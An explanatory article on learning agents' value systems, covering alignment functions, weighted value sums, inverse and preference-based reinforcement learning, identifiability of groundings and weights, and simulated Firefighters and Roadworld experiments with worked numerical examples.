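# Learning agents' value systems from demonstrations and stated preferences

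## Values, their meanings and their weights

Value system learning is the task of inferring, from a person's choices and judgements, what that person's values mean in a particular setting and how much each of them counts. Most of the work comes from artificial intelligence research. A program that plans journeys or negotiates on someone's behalf has to trade one good thing against another, and people disagree about the right balance. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider specifying these priorities by hand error-prone and, where it relies on value surveys, too labour-intensive for large-scale use. They try instead to learn the priorities from examples such as the routes a driver takes, or from people's stated preferences between two routes.

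The notion of a value system comes from psychology. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as desirable goals that apply across many situations and that each person ranks by importance. An action typically involves more than one value, and the trade-off among competing values guides what the person does. Computer scientists have largely adopted this view. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that most base their idea of values on Schwartz's work, which has good empirical support and a structure that suits programming. They also found that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and they suggest distinguishing the terms. Values are the most general of the three. A goal is the form a value takes in a specific context, and a preference is a priority among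 options, goals or values. An observer sees only the preferences and has to infer the values from them.

### From a label to a score

A value label, such as "safety" or "comfort", has no usable meaning until someone specifies how to tell which options promote the value in a given setting and which set it back. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this with an alignment function, which gives each option a number that is higher the more the option promotes the value. (The term is unrelated to "AI alignment" in the general sense.) The set of alignment functions, one per value, is the grounding. The options depend on the setting; a driver's are routes, while a government's might be the outcomes of policies.

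The running example has two routes between the same two places and two values, efficiency and sustainability. The alignment function for efficiency is negative travel time, and the one for sustainability is a negative cost based on fuel consumption, so scores closer to zero are better. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre and scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability. Route 2 follows the highway, takes slightly longer and burns much less fuel, so it scores −2.1 on efficiency and −1.2 on sustainability.

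Neither route is better on both counts, so the grounding alone is not enough to determine which is better overall. The grounding also contains no information about individual drivers, so two drivers can agree on all four numbers and still choose different routes.

### From scores to a ranking

What separates the two drivers is their value systems. An agent's value system (an agent is any person or program that makes choices) is a ranking of the options, ties allowed, that results from combining the grounded values by their importance to that agent. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum: multiply each alignment score by a weight and add. For an option $e$ and values numbered 1 to $m$, the total is

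$$w_1 A_1(e) + w_2 A_2(e) + \dots + w_m A_m(e),$$

where $A_k$ is the alignment function of value $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. By convention the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

Suppose a driver counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, weights 2 and 1 | Total, weights 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −1.87 |
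| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −1.80 |

Route 2, the highway, scores higher overall, although route 1, through the city centre, is better on efficiency, which this driver cares about more. The highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability. Efficiency has twice the weight, so the loss counts as 0.6, which is still less than the gain. Route 1 would score higher only if efficiency counted more than 8/3 times as much as sustainability. The value with the larger weight therefore does not always determine the choice. In some other formal models, the most important value does determine it, and the rest are used only to break ties. Under such a rule, this driver would take route 1.

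The last two columns of the table show the same value system, because dividing both weights by three changes the totals but not the order of the options. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore treat two scoring rules as equivalent when they rank every pair of options the same way. They require a learned rule to be equivalent to the agent's own, but not to match the agent's private numbers, if there are any.

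They also warn that the result depends on the units of the alignment functions. In their example, measuring travel time in units half as large doubles the efficiency scores to −3.6 and −4.2. With the weights still at 2 and 1, the totals become −9.2 for route 1 and −9.6 for route 2, which reverses the ranking even though the roads and the driver are the same. A statement such as "this driver weights efficiency at two thirds" is therefore meaningful only if we know which grounding the weight belongs to.

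### Choices made step by step

A driver usually chooses a route one junction at a time, and each turn affects which roads can be taken next. The standard model for such a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the road segments the car can be on), a set of actions (which segment to take next) and a rule giving the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete route. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

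In the ordinary version, every action also earns a reward, a single number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The multi-objective version replaces the number with a list. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) defines the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as a vector $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ with one entry per objective, and uses a discount factor between 0 and 1 to shrink rewards that arrive later. In value system learning, each objective is a value. When the agent is driving, for example, each road segment earns its own pair of rewards, such as −0.2 for efficiency and −0.1 for sustainability.

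### Three assumptions

To connect this machinery with the two routes, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make three assumptions.

1. The alignment of a trajectory with a value is the sum of the rewards for that value over its steps.
2. An agent's values combine by a positive weighted sum.
3. Agents choose mainly by their values, and other considerations enter only to break ties.

Time and fuel fit the first assumption well, since both add up segment by segment. A value that depends on the whole journey fits less well. For example, whether a driver kept a promise to arrive by noon is not a property of any one road, so a modeller who wanted to include it would have to add the time of day to the state.

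The second assumption allows one value to compensate for another, as sustainability did for the driver above. It also excludes agents who want to set a value back: the least a value can count is nothing at all. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, give simplicity and interpretability as their reasons for the same choice. There is a computational reason too. Because both operations are sums, their order does not matter:

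$$\sum_{k} w_k \sum_{i} R_k(s_i,a_i) \;=\; \sum_{i} \sum_{k} w_k R_k(s_i,a_i),$$

where $R_k(s_i,a_i)$ is the reward for value $k$ at step $i$. On the left, one scores the whole route on each value and then applies the weights. On the right, one applies the weights at every step and then adds up the route. The right-hand form turns the agent's whole value system into one ordinary reward, and any method for ordinary Markov decision processes can take over from there. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges this convenience and adds that a weighted sum may fail to capture the intended behaviour. With a non-linear rule the shortcut disappears, because the rule has to act on the accumulated totals.

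The third assumption matters most when the evidence is behaviour. A driver who takes the highway out of habit, or to collect a child on the way, makes the same observable choice as one who cares about fuel. The model allows habit and errands only as tie-breakers, so it will attribute the choice to sustainability.

### Learning from behaviour and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program finds a rewarding policy through trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations, meaning observed behaviour, and tries to infer the reward that the demonstrator is pursuing. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's actions, such as turning right at a particular intersection, without representing why the expert turned. The researcher guesses a reward, computes how an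 agent pursuing it would behave, compares that with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats. This method assumes that the demonstrator acts more or less rationally; Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that random shocks to individual choices account for behaviour that looks erratic from outside. They also describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in which researchers at Google inferred a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Unlike copied actions, a reward can guide choices on roads that nobody demonstrated. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of such work, adds that the reward must capture a stable preference, since one that also reflects a city's congestion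 or the tendencies of a navigation app will not transfer. Value system learning also requires separating the reward into named values and their weights.

Learning from comparisons uses judgements in place of behaviour. A person looks at two trajectories and judges which is better, either overall or with respect to one value. To turn such answers into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that the person prefers trajectory $\tau$ to trajectory $\tau'$ as

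$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give one half. The 0.8 gap between the two routes on sustainability gives the highway a probability of about 0.69, and the 0.3 gap on efficiency gives the city route about 0.57. Fitting means searching for the scoring function whose probabilities best match the recorded answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes this as often the first of two phases in preference-based reinforcement learning. In the second, the fitted score serves as the reward for training a policy. A researcher who wants to know what someone values may care only about the first phase. Comparisons on one value at a time can supply the grounding,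 and comparisons of the overall choice can supply the weights.

### A model of outcomes

The framework is consequentialist. It ranks options by the good they bring about and treats each value as a different kind of good. Duties and virtues don't count separately. For instance, it represents a rule against speeding only as the chance that breaking the rule leads to a state where someone has detected and punished the offence. McKinlay and colleagues attribute the popularity of this approach to the prevalence of utility functions and reinforcement learning, and to its history in economics. They also collect weaknesses from the literature, including difficulty with values that are hard to measure on a common scale and a limited fit with how people reason about morals.

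Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesise that an artificial agent can use their model to represent the results of human deliberation precisely enough, however people arrive at them. They do not claim that the model describes human moral thinking, and they cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that fast intuitions drive most moral judgements and deliberate calculation plays a minor part. They leave testing the hypothesis to future work. Their own experiments could not test it, because the agents were simulations programmed to follow a weighted sum.

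### Where the list of values comes from

So far the labels "efficiency" and "sustainability" have been given, but somebody has to choose them. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) describe a process called value inference, whose first step, value identification, finds the values relevant to a context. General lists such as Schwartz's are often too broad for this, and priorities shift with circumstances. For example, someone who ordinarily puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. The second step, value system estimation, works out how each person ranks the identified values. The last step, aggregation, combines the individual systems into one for the group, and the choice of rule for doing so is an ethical one. A utilitarian rule picks the consensus closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule picks the one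 that minimises the distance to the person furthest from it.

Liscio and colleagues doubt that an algorithm can do all this from behaviour alone, because actions often leave the values behind them implicit. Questionnaire answers, however, tend to be incomplete and hypothetical. The researchers therefore want to use people's stated justifications as well as their behaviour, and to let people correct the results. In their example, a citizen named Amber takes part in an online deliberation about pandemic rules, and her estimated value system differs sharply from society's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the system may have misinterpreted her behaviour, or the estimate may be right and her values may differ from other people's. The discrepancy does not show which explanation is correct, so Amber's software agent has to ask her.

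None of the three steps establishes what the values mean. Knowing that Amber ranks freedom above safety is not enough to determine which of two draft regulations better promotes freedom. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues point out that value inference leaves out value learning, the task of eliciting how well particular decisions align with a value.

The methods in this field take the list of value labels as given. They first learn the grounding of those labels, then use it to learn each agent's weights. The two tasks can use different data, so a questionnaire could supply the grounding and observed behaviour the weights. But both tasks are limited to the values on the list. If the list omits scenery, a driver who takes the coast road for its views will appear to care about whichever listed value that road serves.

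The division also assumes that the people studied understand the labels in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is reasonable in some professional settings, such as medicine, where terms like autonomy and beneficence have fairly settled meanings, but they concede that it may fail in a multicultural society. Their example is fairness, which can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal distribution of the workload to another. These two people could both give fairness a weight of one half and still disagree about what it is.

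## Learning what each value means from labelled comparisons

A driver's overall choices depend only on the weighted total, and many combinations of grounding and weights produce the same total. For the driver with weights of 2/3 for efficiency and 1/3 for sustainability, doubling every sustainability score and halving the weight on sustainability to 1/6 leaves every total unchanged. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives 0.8 for efficiency and 0.2 for sustainability, and the ranking of routes stays the same. One researcher could report that efficiency has two thirds of the weight and another that it has four fifths, and no observation of the driver's choices would show either to be wrong.

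A change of units is the mildest case. Suppose a researcher scores "sustainability" as the average of the time score and the fuel score, and gives efficiency a weight of 1/3 and this mixture a weight of 2/3. The total is

$$\tfrac13 A_{\text{time}} + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\,(A_{\text{time}} + A_{\text{fuel}}) = \tfrac23 A_{\text{time}} + \tfrac13 A_{\text{fuel}},$$

which is exactly what it was before, except that the driver now seems to care mostly about sustainability. In general, if $\mathbf{A}(e)$ is the list of alignment scores for option $e$ and $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights, then

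$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{A}(e) = \left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}M^{-1}\right)\left(M\,\mathbf{A}(e)\right)$$

for any invertible matrix $M$, meaning any linear recombination of the scores that another matrix, $M^{-1}$, can undo. The rule that weights must not be negative excludes some recombinations. Under the mixture above, a driver who cares more about fuel than about time would need a negative weight on efficiency, so data from such a driver would rule the mixture out. Every change of units survives, however, whoever the drivers are.

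The problem also appears with real data. In their 2025 study of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used the choices of 388 Swiss rail passengers. As a baseline, they trained their network on the overall choices, with no information about values. It reproduced about 96 per cent of the choices, but its scores for time, cost and comfort matched direct comparisons on those values in only about half of cases or fewer. A close fit to someone's choices therefore doesn't show that the part of the model labelled "comfort" measures comfort.

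### Asking about one value at a time

The remedy is to ask a separate question for each value, such as which of two routes is more sustainable, whatever their other merits. The answers rule out mixtures of values if the pairs are well chosen. Comparing the city route with the highway doesn't help, because the highway scores better both on sustainability and on the average of efficiency and sustainability. Comparing the highway with a slow back road does help. The back road scores −3.0 on efficiency and −1.0 on sustainability, so it burns the least fuel of the three routes but has the worst average, −2.0. A single judgment that it is more sustainable than the highway therefore rules out the average.

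Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain why researchers can't replace the comparison questions by watching people who pursue a single value, such as drivers told to use as little fuel as possible. Suppose an agent can take action a, b or c and always takes a. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 would explain this, and so would rewards of 3, 1 and 2. The demonstrations show that a is best but not how b and c rank.

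That order matters because people with several values often choose compromises. With the back road added, the city route is the most efficient and the back road is the most sustainable. The highway comes second on both, so it would never appear in a demonstration of either value. Yet the driver with weights 2/3 and 1/3 takes it, because its total is −1.80, compared with −1.87 for the city route and −2.33 for the back road. A grounding that scores second-best options incorrectly will therefore fail on the choices that reveal the weights.

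Comparisons cover second-best options, since a researcher can ask about any pair. But yes-or-no answers give only the order of the options. The supplement to the 2025 study illustrates the problem this can cause with three options and two values. On value 1, the order is option 1, option 3, option 2, and on value 2 it is the reverse. Both of the following groundings fit these orders.

| | Grounding A: value 1, value 2 | Grounding B: value 1, value 2 |
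|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| Option 2 | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 1.0 |
| Option 3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |

The agent prefers option 1 to option 2 and option 2 to option 3. Under grounding A, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this ranking, giving the options totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. No weights reproduce it under grounding B, because preferring option 1 to option 2 requires a larger weight on value 1, and any such weights put option 3 above option 2. A researcher who happened to learn grounding B would have to conclude that the agent does not follow a weighted sum.

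One solution is to fit the grounding and the weights together, using the overall choices to help select among groundings that agree with the labels. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did this with the rail data. A single value system for all passengers reproduced 80.7 per cent of choices when they fitted the two together, compared with 75.0 per cent when they fixed the grounding first. Both versions matched every value-specific label.

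The drawback is that the choices can influence what the values mean. The researchers had labelled one train journey as more comfortable than another only if it had both fewer changes and a more frequent service, which left 28 per cent of the comfort comparisons open. The fitted value system put nearly all its weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that the model exploited the open cases by treating whichever journey the passengers chose as more comfortable.

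### Graded labels

In their 2026 paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the two tasks apart and ask for more informative labels instead. Each entry in the training data consists of two trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and a number $y$ between 0 and 1 for how much better $\tau$ is on one value. A label of 0.5 means that the two are equally good, and labels near 0 or 1 mean that one is far better. The exact number comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, here in a shorter equivalent form:

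$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A(\tau)-A(\tau'))}}.$$

The researchers use it as a fixed conversion from a gap in alignment to a degree of preference, not as a probability. The gap of 0.8 between the highway and the city route on sustainability becomes a label of 0.69, and anyone who knows the label can calculate the gap from it. A yes-or-no label would lose the size of the gap, because it would be 1 whether the gap was 0.8 or 8.

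The learner is a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable parameters $\theta$. Its input is a description of one step, such as the fuel and time for a road segment, and its output is that step's reward for the value in question. Training repeats four operations:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs.
2. Add up the network's rewards along each trajectory to get its current alignment score.
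3. Put the two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula to get a predicted degree of preference, $p_\theta$.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly so that the predictions move towards the labels.

The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the data set $D$:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(\tau,\tau',y)\in D} \Big[\, y\log p_\theta + (1-y)\log(1-p_\theta)\Big].$$

For each pair, the loss is smallest when $p_\theta$ equals $y$. If the network scores the highway 0.2 above the city route, its prediction is 0.55 and the loss is about 0.66. Widening the gap to 0.8 raises the prediction to 0.69 and lowers the loss to its minimum of about 0.62. Widening it further raises the loss again, so the graded label penalizes gaps that are too large as well as too small. With a yes-or-no label of 1, the loss becomes $-\log p_\theta$, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so the label sets no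 upper limit on the gap. The procedure then runs again from the start for the next value, using that value's labels.

Yes-or-no answers can still show the size of a gap if many people answer the same question, but only if the split in their answers depends on the gap as the formula requires. If 69 out of 100 people judge the highway more sustainable, their average answer is the same 0.69. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention pooling answers as a possible source of labels. When everyone gives the same answer, the pooled label is 1 and again doesn't fix the scale.

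Graded labels have a weakness when the gap is large. A gap of 10 corresponds to a label of 0.99995 and a gap of 12 to one of 0.999994. Distinguishing the two requires more precision than a human judge could provide, though a simulator can supply it.

### What the labels guarantee

Three mathematical results support the method. The first concerns a single value and assumes that the network can represent the true reward and that training has minimized the loss. If a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories in the data, the learned scores equal the true scores plus one unknown constant, because each label fixes the gap between two trajectories' scores and the gaps add up along the chain. For example, if the highway scores 0.8 higher than the city route and the back road scores 0.2 higher than the highway, the back road scores 1.0 higher than the city route, even though nobody compared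 them. If the chain is broken, such as when labellers compare northern routes only with each other and southern routes only with each other, each group has its own unknown constant. The result covers only trajectories in the data.

The second result covers several values at once and assumes that agents rank options by weighted sums. It describes how a learned grounding can differ from the true one without changing any agent's ranking. Each value's scores can have a different constant added, because a constant raises every option's total equally. The scores can also be multiplied, but only by a positive factor that is the same for every value. Doubling the sustainability scores alone would bring back the scale problem. Scores learned perfectly from graded labels meet the condition because they differ from the true scores only by added constants.

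The number of comparisons needed depends on the form of the reward. The third result covers a reward that is linear in $p$ features of each step, such as a fixed number of points per litre of fuel and per minute. In the best case, comparisons among $p+1$ trajectories are enough to recover the reward exactly for every possible trajectory. With two features, this means three routes that do not lie on one line when plotted by total fuel and total time. If they do, as when every extra litre comes with the same number of extra minutes, it is impossible to tell from the labels whether the judge was responding to fuel or to time. The researchers add that in practice nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which trajectories to choose, so real data sets need to be much larger.

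### Two simulated tests

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments, where they knew the true scores because they had written or adapted them.

| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| States | 400 situations in a burning high-rise | 714 road segments in Shanghai |
| Values | Professionalism, proximity | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
| Labelled pairs | 10,000, from 9,000 trajectories | 7,000, from 2,500 trajectories |
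| Learner | Network with three hidden layers | One linear layer |
| Preferences preserved | 98.7 to 99.5% | 100% |

In Firefighters, a state records the intensity of the fire, the number of people still inside, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the situation, and the firefighter's health. The firefighter can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment, or gather information. Professionalism means following good practice, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the consequences. Evacuating people earns the full 1.0 for proximity while anyone remains inside, but its score for professionalism falls as the fire grows. Gathering information when the firefighter knows little about the situation earns 1.0 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. An action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated earns −1 for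 both.

Roadworld uses part of the real Shanghai road network. A state is the road segment the car is on, an action is the choice of the next segment, and transitions are deterministic. The three scores are the negatives of fuel consumption, a comfort cost that is higher on faster roads, and travel time. Each cost is the segment's length multiplied by a constant for its road type. The researchers then rescaled the costs so that the three values had similar ranges.

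For training data, they generated trajectories of up to 50 steps by mixing actions that served the value with random ones, so the pool contained both good and poor trajectories, as the argument about second-best options requires. They repeated each experiment ten times.

Their main measure is preference prediction accuracy, the share of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories that the true and learned groundings rank the same way under a given set of weights. A grounding can rank either trajectory higher or rank the two as equal, which here means within 0.04 of each other. Using several sets of weights matters because putting all the weight on professionalism tests only whether the network learned professionalism, whereas weights of 0.4 and 0.6 also test whether the scales of the two values match. In Firefighters, accuracy was 98.7 per cent with all the weight on proximity, 99.5 per cent with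 all of it on professionalism, and between those figures for the four mixtures.

Roadworld was an easy test, which makes the perfect score there less impressive. The network's three inputs were the negative fuel, comfort and time costs, and the true score for each value was one of those inputs. To learn sustainability, the network only had to identify which of the three inputs to use. The third mathematical result implies that four well-chosen routes would have been enough.

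Firefighters is harder because an action's score depends on the situation. Preparing equipment scores 0.5 for professionalism if the equipment is not ready and −1 if it is, so the network has to learn how actions and situations combine. The labels also apply only to whole trajectories, so training has to determine which of the 50 steps account for them. Comparisons can't fully determine the score of each step. When all trajectories have 50 steps, adding 0.1 to every step's score raises every total by 5 and changes no comparison. The researchers restricted the network's output to between −1 and 1, the range of the true scores, which limits how far the scores can shift in this way. The remaining errors were small enough that the researchers could still recover the simulated firefighters' weights almost exactly.

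These accuracies measure agreement with the labels, which may themselves misrepresent the value. The reward table in the accepted manuscript gives an evacuation a slightly lower professionalism score when the firefighter knows the building well, although the written description of the value implies the opposite. A network that learns from such a table will reproduce this oddity.

Results with coarser labels are somewhat weaker. In the 2026 follow-up on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used only three labels (better, worse or indifferent) in a version of Firefighters. On comparisons held back from training, the learned grounding agreed with the simulated agents 96.7 per cent of the time on professionalism and 95.1 per cent on proximity. An earlier algorithm, which learned from a fixed data set instead of requesting new comparisons during training, reached about 86 per cent on each.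 In a second environment, where a car drives through a grid of streets, agreement was 88.6 per cent for achievement, 88.3 for safety and 74.8 for comfort. The follow-up also differed from the earlier paper in its data, networks and measure, so the coarser labels may not account for the whole gap between 99 and 96 per cent.

### Ratings, user studies and ethicists

A formula generated all of these labels. In a real application, a person would have to supply them, and labelling 10,000 comparisons at one minute each would take more than 160 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the need for human experts limits the amount of training data. They expect observed behaviour, which the second task uses, to be easier to collect.

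They suggest ratings as a lighter substitute. A judge rates each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum, and the ratings replace the alignment scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the highway gets 4 out of 5 for sustainability and the city route gets 2, the gap is 2 and the label is 0.88. On a ten-point scale, the same opinion might be 8 and 4, which gives a gap of 4 and a label of 0.98. This difference causes problems if judges rate sustainability out of ten and efficiency out of five, but it is harmless if every value uses the same scale, because multiplying all the ratings by a common factor changes no ranking.

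Equal scales do not fully solve the problem either. Judges tend to use the whole scale, so on each value they may rate the best route 5 and the worst 1, even if the routes differ greatly in fuel and hardly at all in time. A trivial difference in time would then look as large in the ratings as a big difference in fuel, and the weights learned afterwards would have to compensate.

In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues worked with staff at two Barcelona hospitals on how to find out what four principles mean in practice: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Such a study produces an alignment function for each principle. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count this as a form of value learning from highly structured demonstrations. The approach suits medicine because, unlike driving, medicine has a short,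 settled list of principles, which trained people apply every day.

In another tradition, systems learn principles instead of scores. Anderson and Anderson, in *GenEth*, hold that explicit principles should guide autonomous systems and that a consensus of ethicists should determine them. Their program conducts a dialogue with ethicists and turns their judgements into a principle by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples. The principle determines which action is preferable when duties conflict. People can read and dispute it, which is hard to do with the parameters of a neural network.

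But the rule sets both the meaning and the priority of the duties in one step, for everyone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that the learned principles may not correspond to actual human values and that the method assumes all stakeholders have the same preferences. A single expert answer may be what designers want for a care robot that must meet a common standard, but it is of little use in a program that represents one patient who puts autonomy first and another who puts safety first.

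### Whether people mean the same thing

Pooling labels from several people makes sense only if they understand the value in a similar way. Suppose judges compare the highway with the city route for comfort. Half give the highway 0.9 because they find fast roads restful, and the other half give it 0.1 because they find them tiring. The loss is smallest at the average, 0.5, so the learned grounding would rate the two routes as equally comfortable, which none of the judges believes.

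In Roadworld, the researchers decided what comfort means themselves. They gave primary roads a comfort cost of 30 per unit of length and residential streets a cost of 1, so "comfort" here means comfort for someone who dislikes speed. The labels came from these costs, which all the simulated drivers shared.

The argument for assuming that people agree on what each value means is that those who grow up in one society learn its values together, even if they later rank them differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a measure, coherence, that could test this assumption. Coherence is the average share of people's value-specific comparisons that a shared grounding reproduces. There is near-consensus if some grounding has a coherence close to 1.

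None of the experiments so far tests the assumption. The simulated agents shared one grounding by design. In the rail study coherence reached 1.0, but the researchers had generated the value labels from their own rules about time, cost, changes and frequency of service, without asking the 388 passengers what comfort meant to them.

The researchers also warn that a poor choice of representatives to supply the labels could bias the grounding, and that accidental correlations in the data could tie a value to the wrong attribute. In Shanghai, for example, the roads that save fuel often save time as well. If judges saw only such roads, the network could learn travel time instead of sustainability, even if they graded every pair correctly.

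If a test revealed two camps with different ideas of comfort, a researcher could fit a separate grounding for each. This would capture the disagreement but make the camps' weights harder to compare. A weight of 0.8 in one camp and 2/3 in the other might reflect a real difference in priorities or only a difference in scale, as with the single driver whose sustainability scores doubled.

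## Recovering value weights from observed behaviour

Once researchers have a grounding, they only need to learn the agent's weight for each value, which means two numbers for a firefighter and three for a driver in Roadworld. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer these weights from the agent's behaviour, without asking it anything.

We can't tell which value an agent weights more by checking which one its actions serve best, as the simulated firefighters show. Each row below gives the average alignment scores for an agent with different weights, over 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps.

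| Weights (professionalism, proximity) | Average professionalism | Average proximity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 4.262 | 3.509 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 4.398 | 3.417 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 4.532 | 3.275 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 4.639 | 3.154 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 4.777 | 3.045 |
| 1, 0 | 4.891 | 2.910 |

Every agent scores higher on professionalism than on proximity, even the one that gives professionalism no weight. Containing a fire, for example, earns 0.8 for professionalism and only 0.2 for proximity, so an agent that does it purely for the sake of the people inside still earns more for professionalism. Totals depend on the environment as well as on the agent, so a researcher can learn about the weights only by comparing the agent's totals with those that other weights would have produced in the same building.

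### A probability for every trajectory

That comparison requires a model of how weights lead to behaviour. Assuming that agents always choose the best trajectory is too strict, because a single slip could then rule out every possible set of weights. The usual alternative is the maximum-entropy model, which Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, set out for agents with several objectives. It makes better trajectories exponentially more likely:

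$$P(\tau \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}(\tau)}}{Z(\mathbf{w})}, \qquad Z(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}(\tau')}.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}(\tau)$ is the weighted sum of the trajectory's alignment scores, and $Z$ is the sum of the same exponential over every trajectory the agent could have taken from the same starting point. With only two possible trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their weighted sums. The name comes from entropy, a measure of randomness. Of all distributions with a given average score on each value, this one has the highest entropy, so using it adds no assumptions about the agent beyond those averages.

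The model's choice probabilities depend on the overall size of the weights, which doesn't affect a ranking. For the driver with weights of 2/3 on efficiency and 1/3 on sustainability, the highway's total is only 0.07 better than the city route's, so the probability of choosing the highway is 0.52 if these are the only two routes. Multiplying both weights by 30 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the probability to 0.88. The ratio of the weights still represents the driver's priorities, and their size represents how consistently the driver acts on them. Two drivers with the same value system can therefore have different weights, so a researcher comparing their priorities should first divide each driver's weights by their sum.

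### Guess, compute, compare, adjust

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues search for the weights with a version of this model called deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The search starts from arbitrary weights between 0 and 1 and repeats five operations:

1. Combine the value rewards into a single reward for each state and action, using the current weights.
2. Compute the policy that these weights imply.
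3. Calculate how often that policy visits each state and takes each action there.
4. Subtract the demonstrator's visit counts from these.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference.

The second operation is the hardest. A firefighter with seven actions and 50 steps has about $10^{42}$ possible sequences of actions, far too many to list. A procedure called soft value iteration avoids listing them by working backwards. It finds the value of being in each state with one step left, uses that to find the value with two steps left, and so on. The resulting policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it. In Firefighters, one full pass covers 1,200 states, 7 actions and 50 steps, or 420,000 combinations, which is little work for a computer. (The 1,200 states are the 400 situations multiplied by the floors the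 firefighter can be on, and the seven actions include going up or down the stairs.)

The third operation runs forwards from the probabilities of the starting states. It applies the policy and the environment's transition rule for 50 steps and adds up the expected visits.

The adjustment in the last operation follows from maximising the probability of the demonstrations. Averaged over the demonstrated trajectories, the logarithm of that probability is

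$$\ell(\mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{A}} - \log Z(\mathbf{w}),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{A}}$ is the list of the demonstrator's average scores. The first term changes with weight $w_k$ at the rate $\bar A_k$, the demonstrator's average total on value $k$. The second changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial w_k} = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau\mid\mathbf{w})\,A_k(\tau),$$

which is the total that the learner, meaning the policy computed from the current weights, can expect on the same value. Treating $-\ell$ as the loss to minimise, the gradient for each weight is therefore the learner's expected total on that value minus the demonstrator's. Visit counts give the same quantity, because a total is just the number of visits times the reward per visit:

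$$g_k = \sum_{s,a}\big(\hat\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big)R_k(s,a), \qquad w_k \leftarrow w_k - \lambda\, g_k.$$

The learner's visit counts are $\hat\mu$, the demonstrator's are $\mu$, and $\lambda$ is a small step size. The weight on a value goes up if the learner achieves less of that value than the demonstrator does, and down if the learner achieves more.

### One step in Firefighters

Suppose the demonstrator's weights are 0.4 for professionalism and 0.6 for proximity, and the first guess is 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are in the table above.

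| | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 4.398 | 3.417 |
| Demonstrator, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 4.532 | 3.275 |
| Gradient (learner minus demonstrator) | −0.134 | +0.142 |
| New weights, step size 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.729 |

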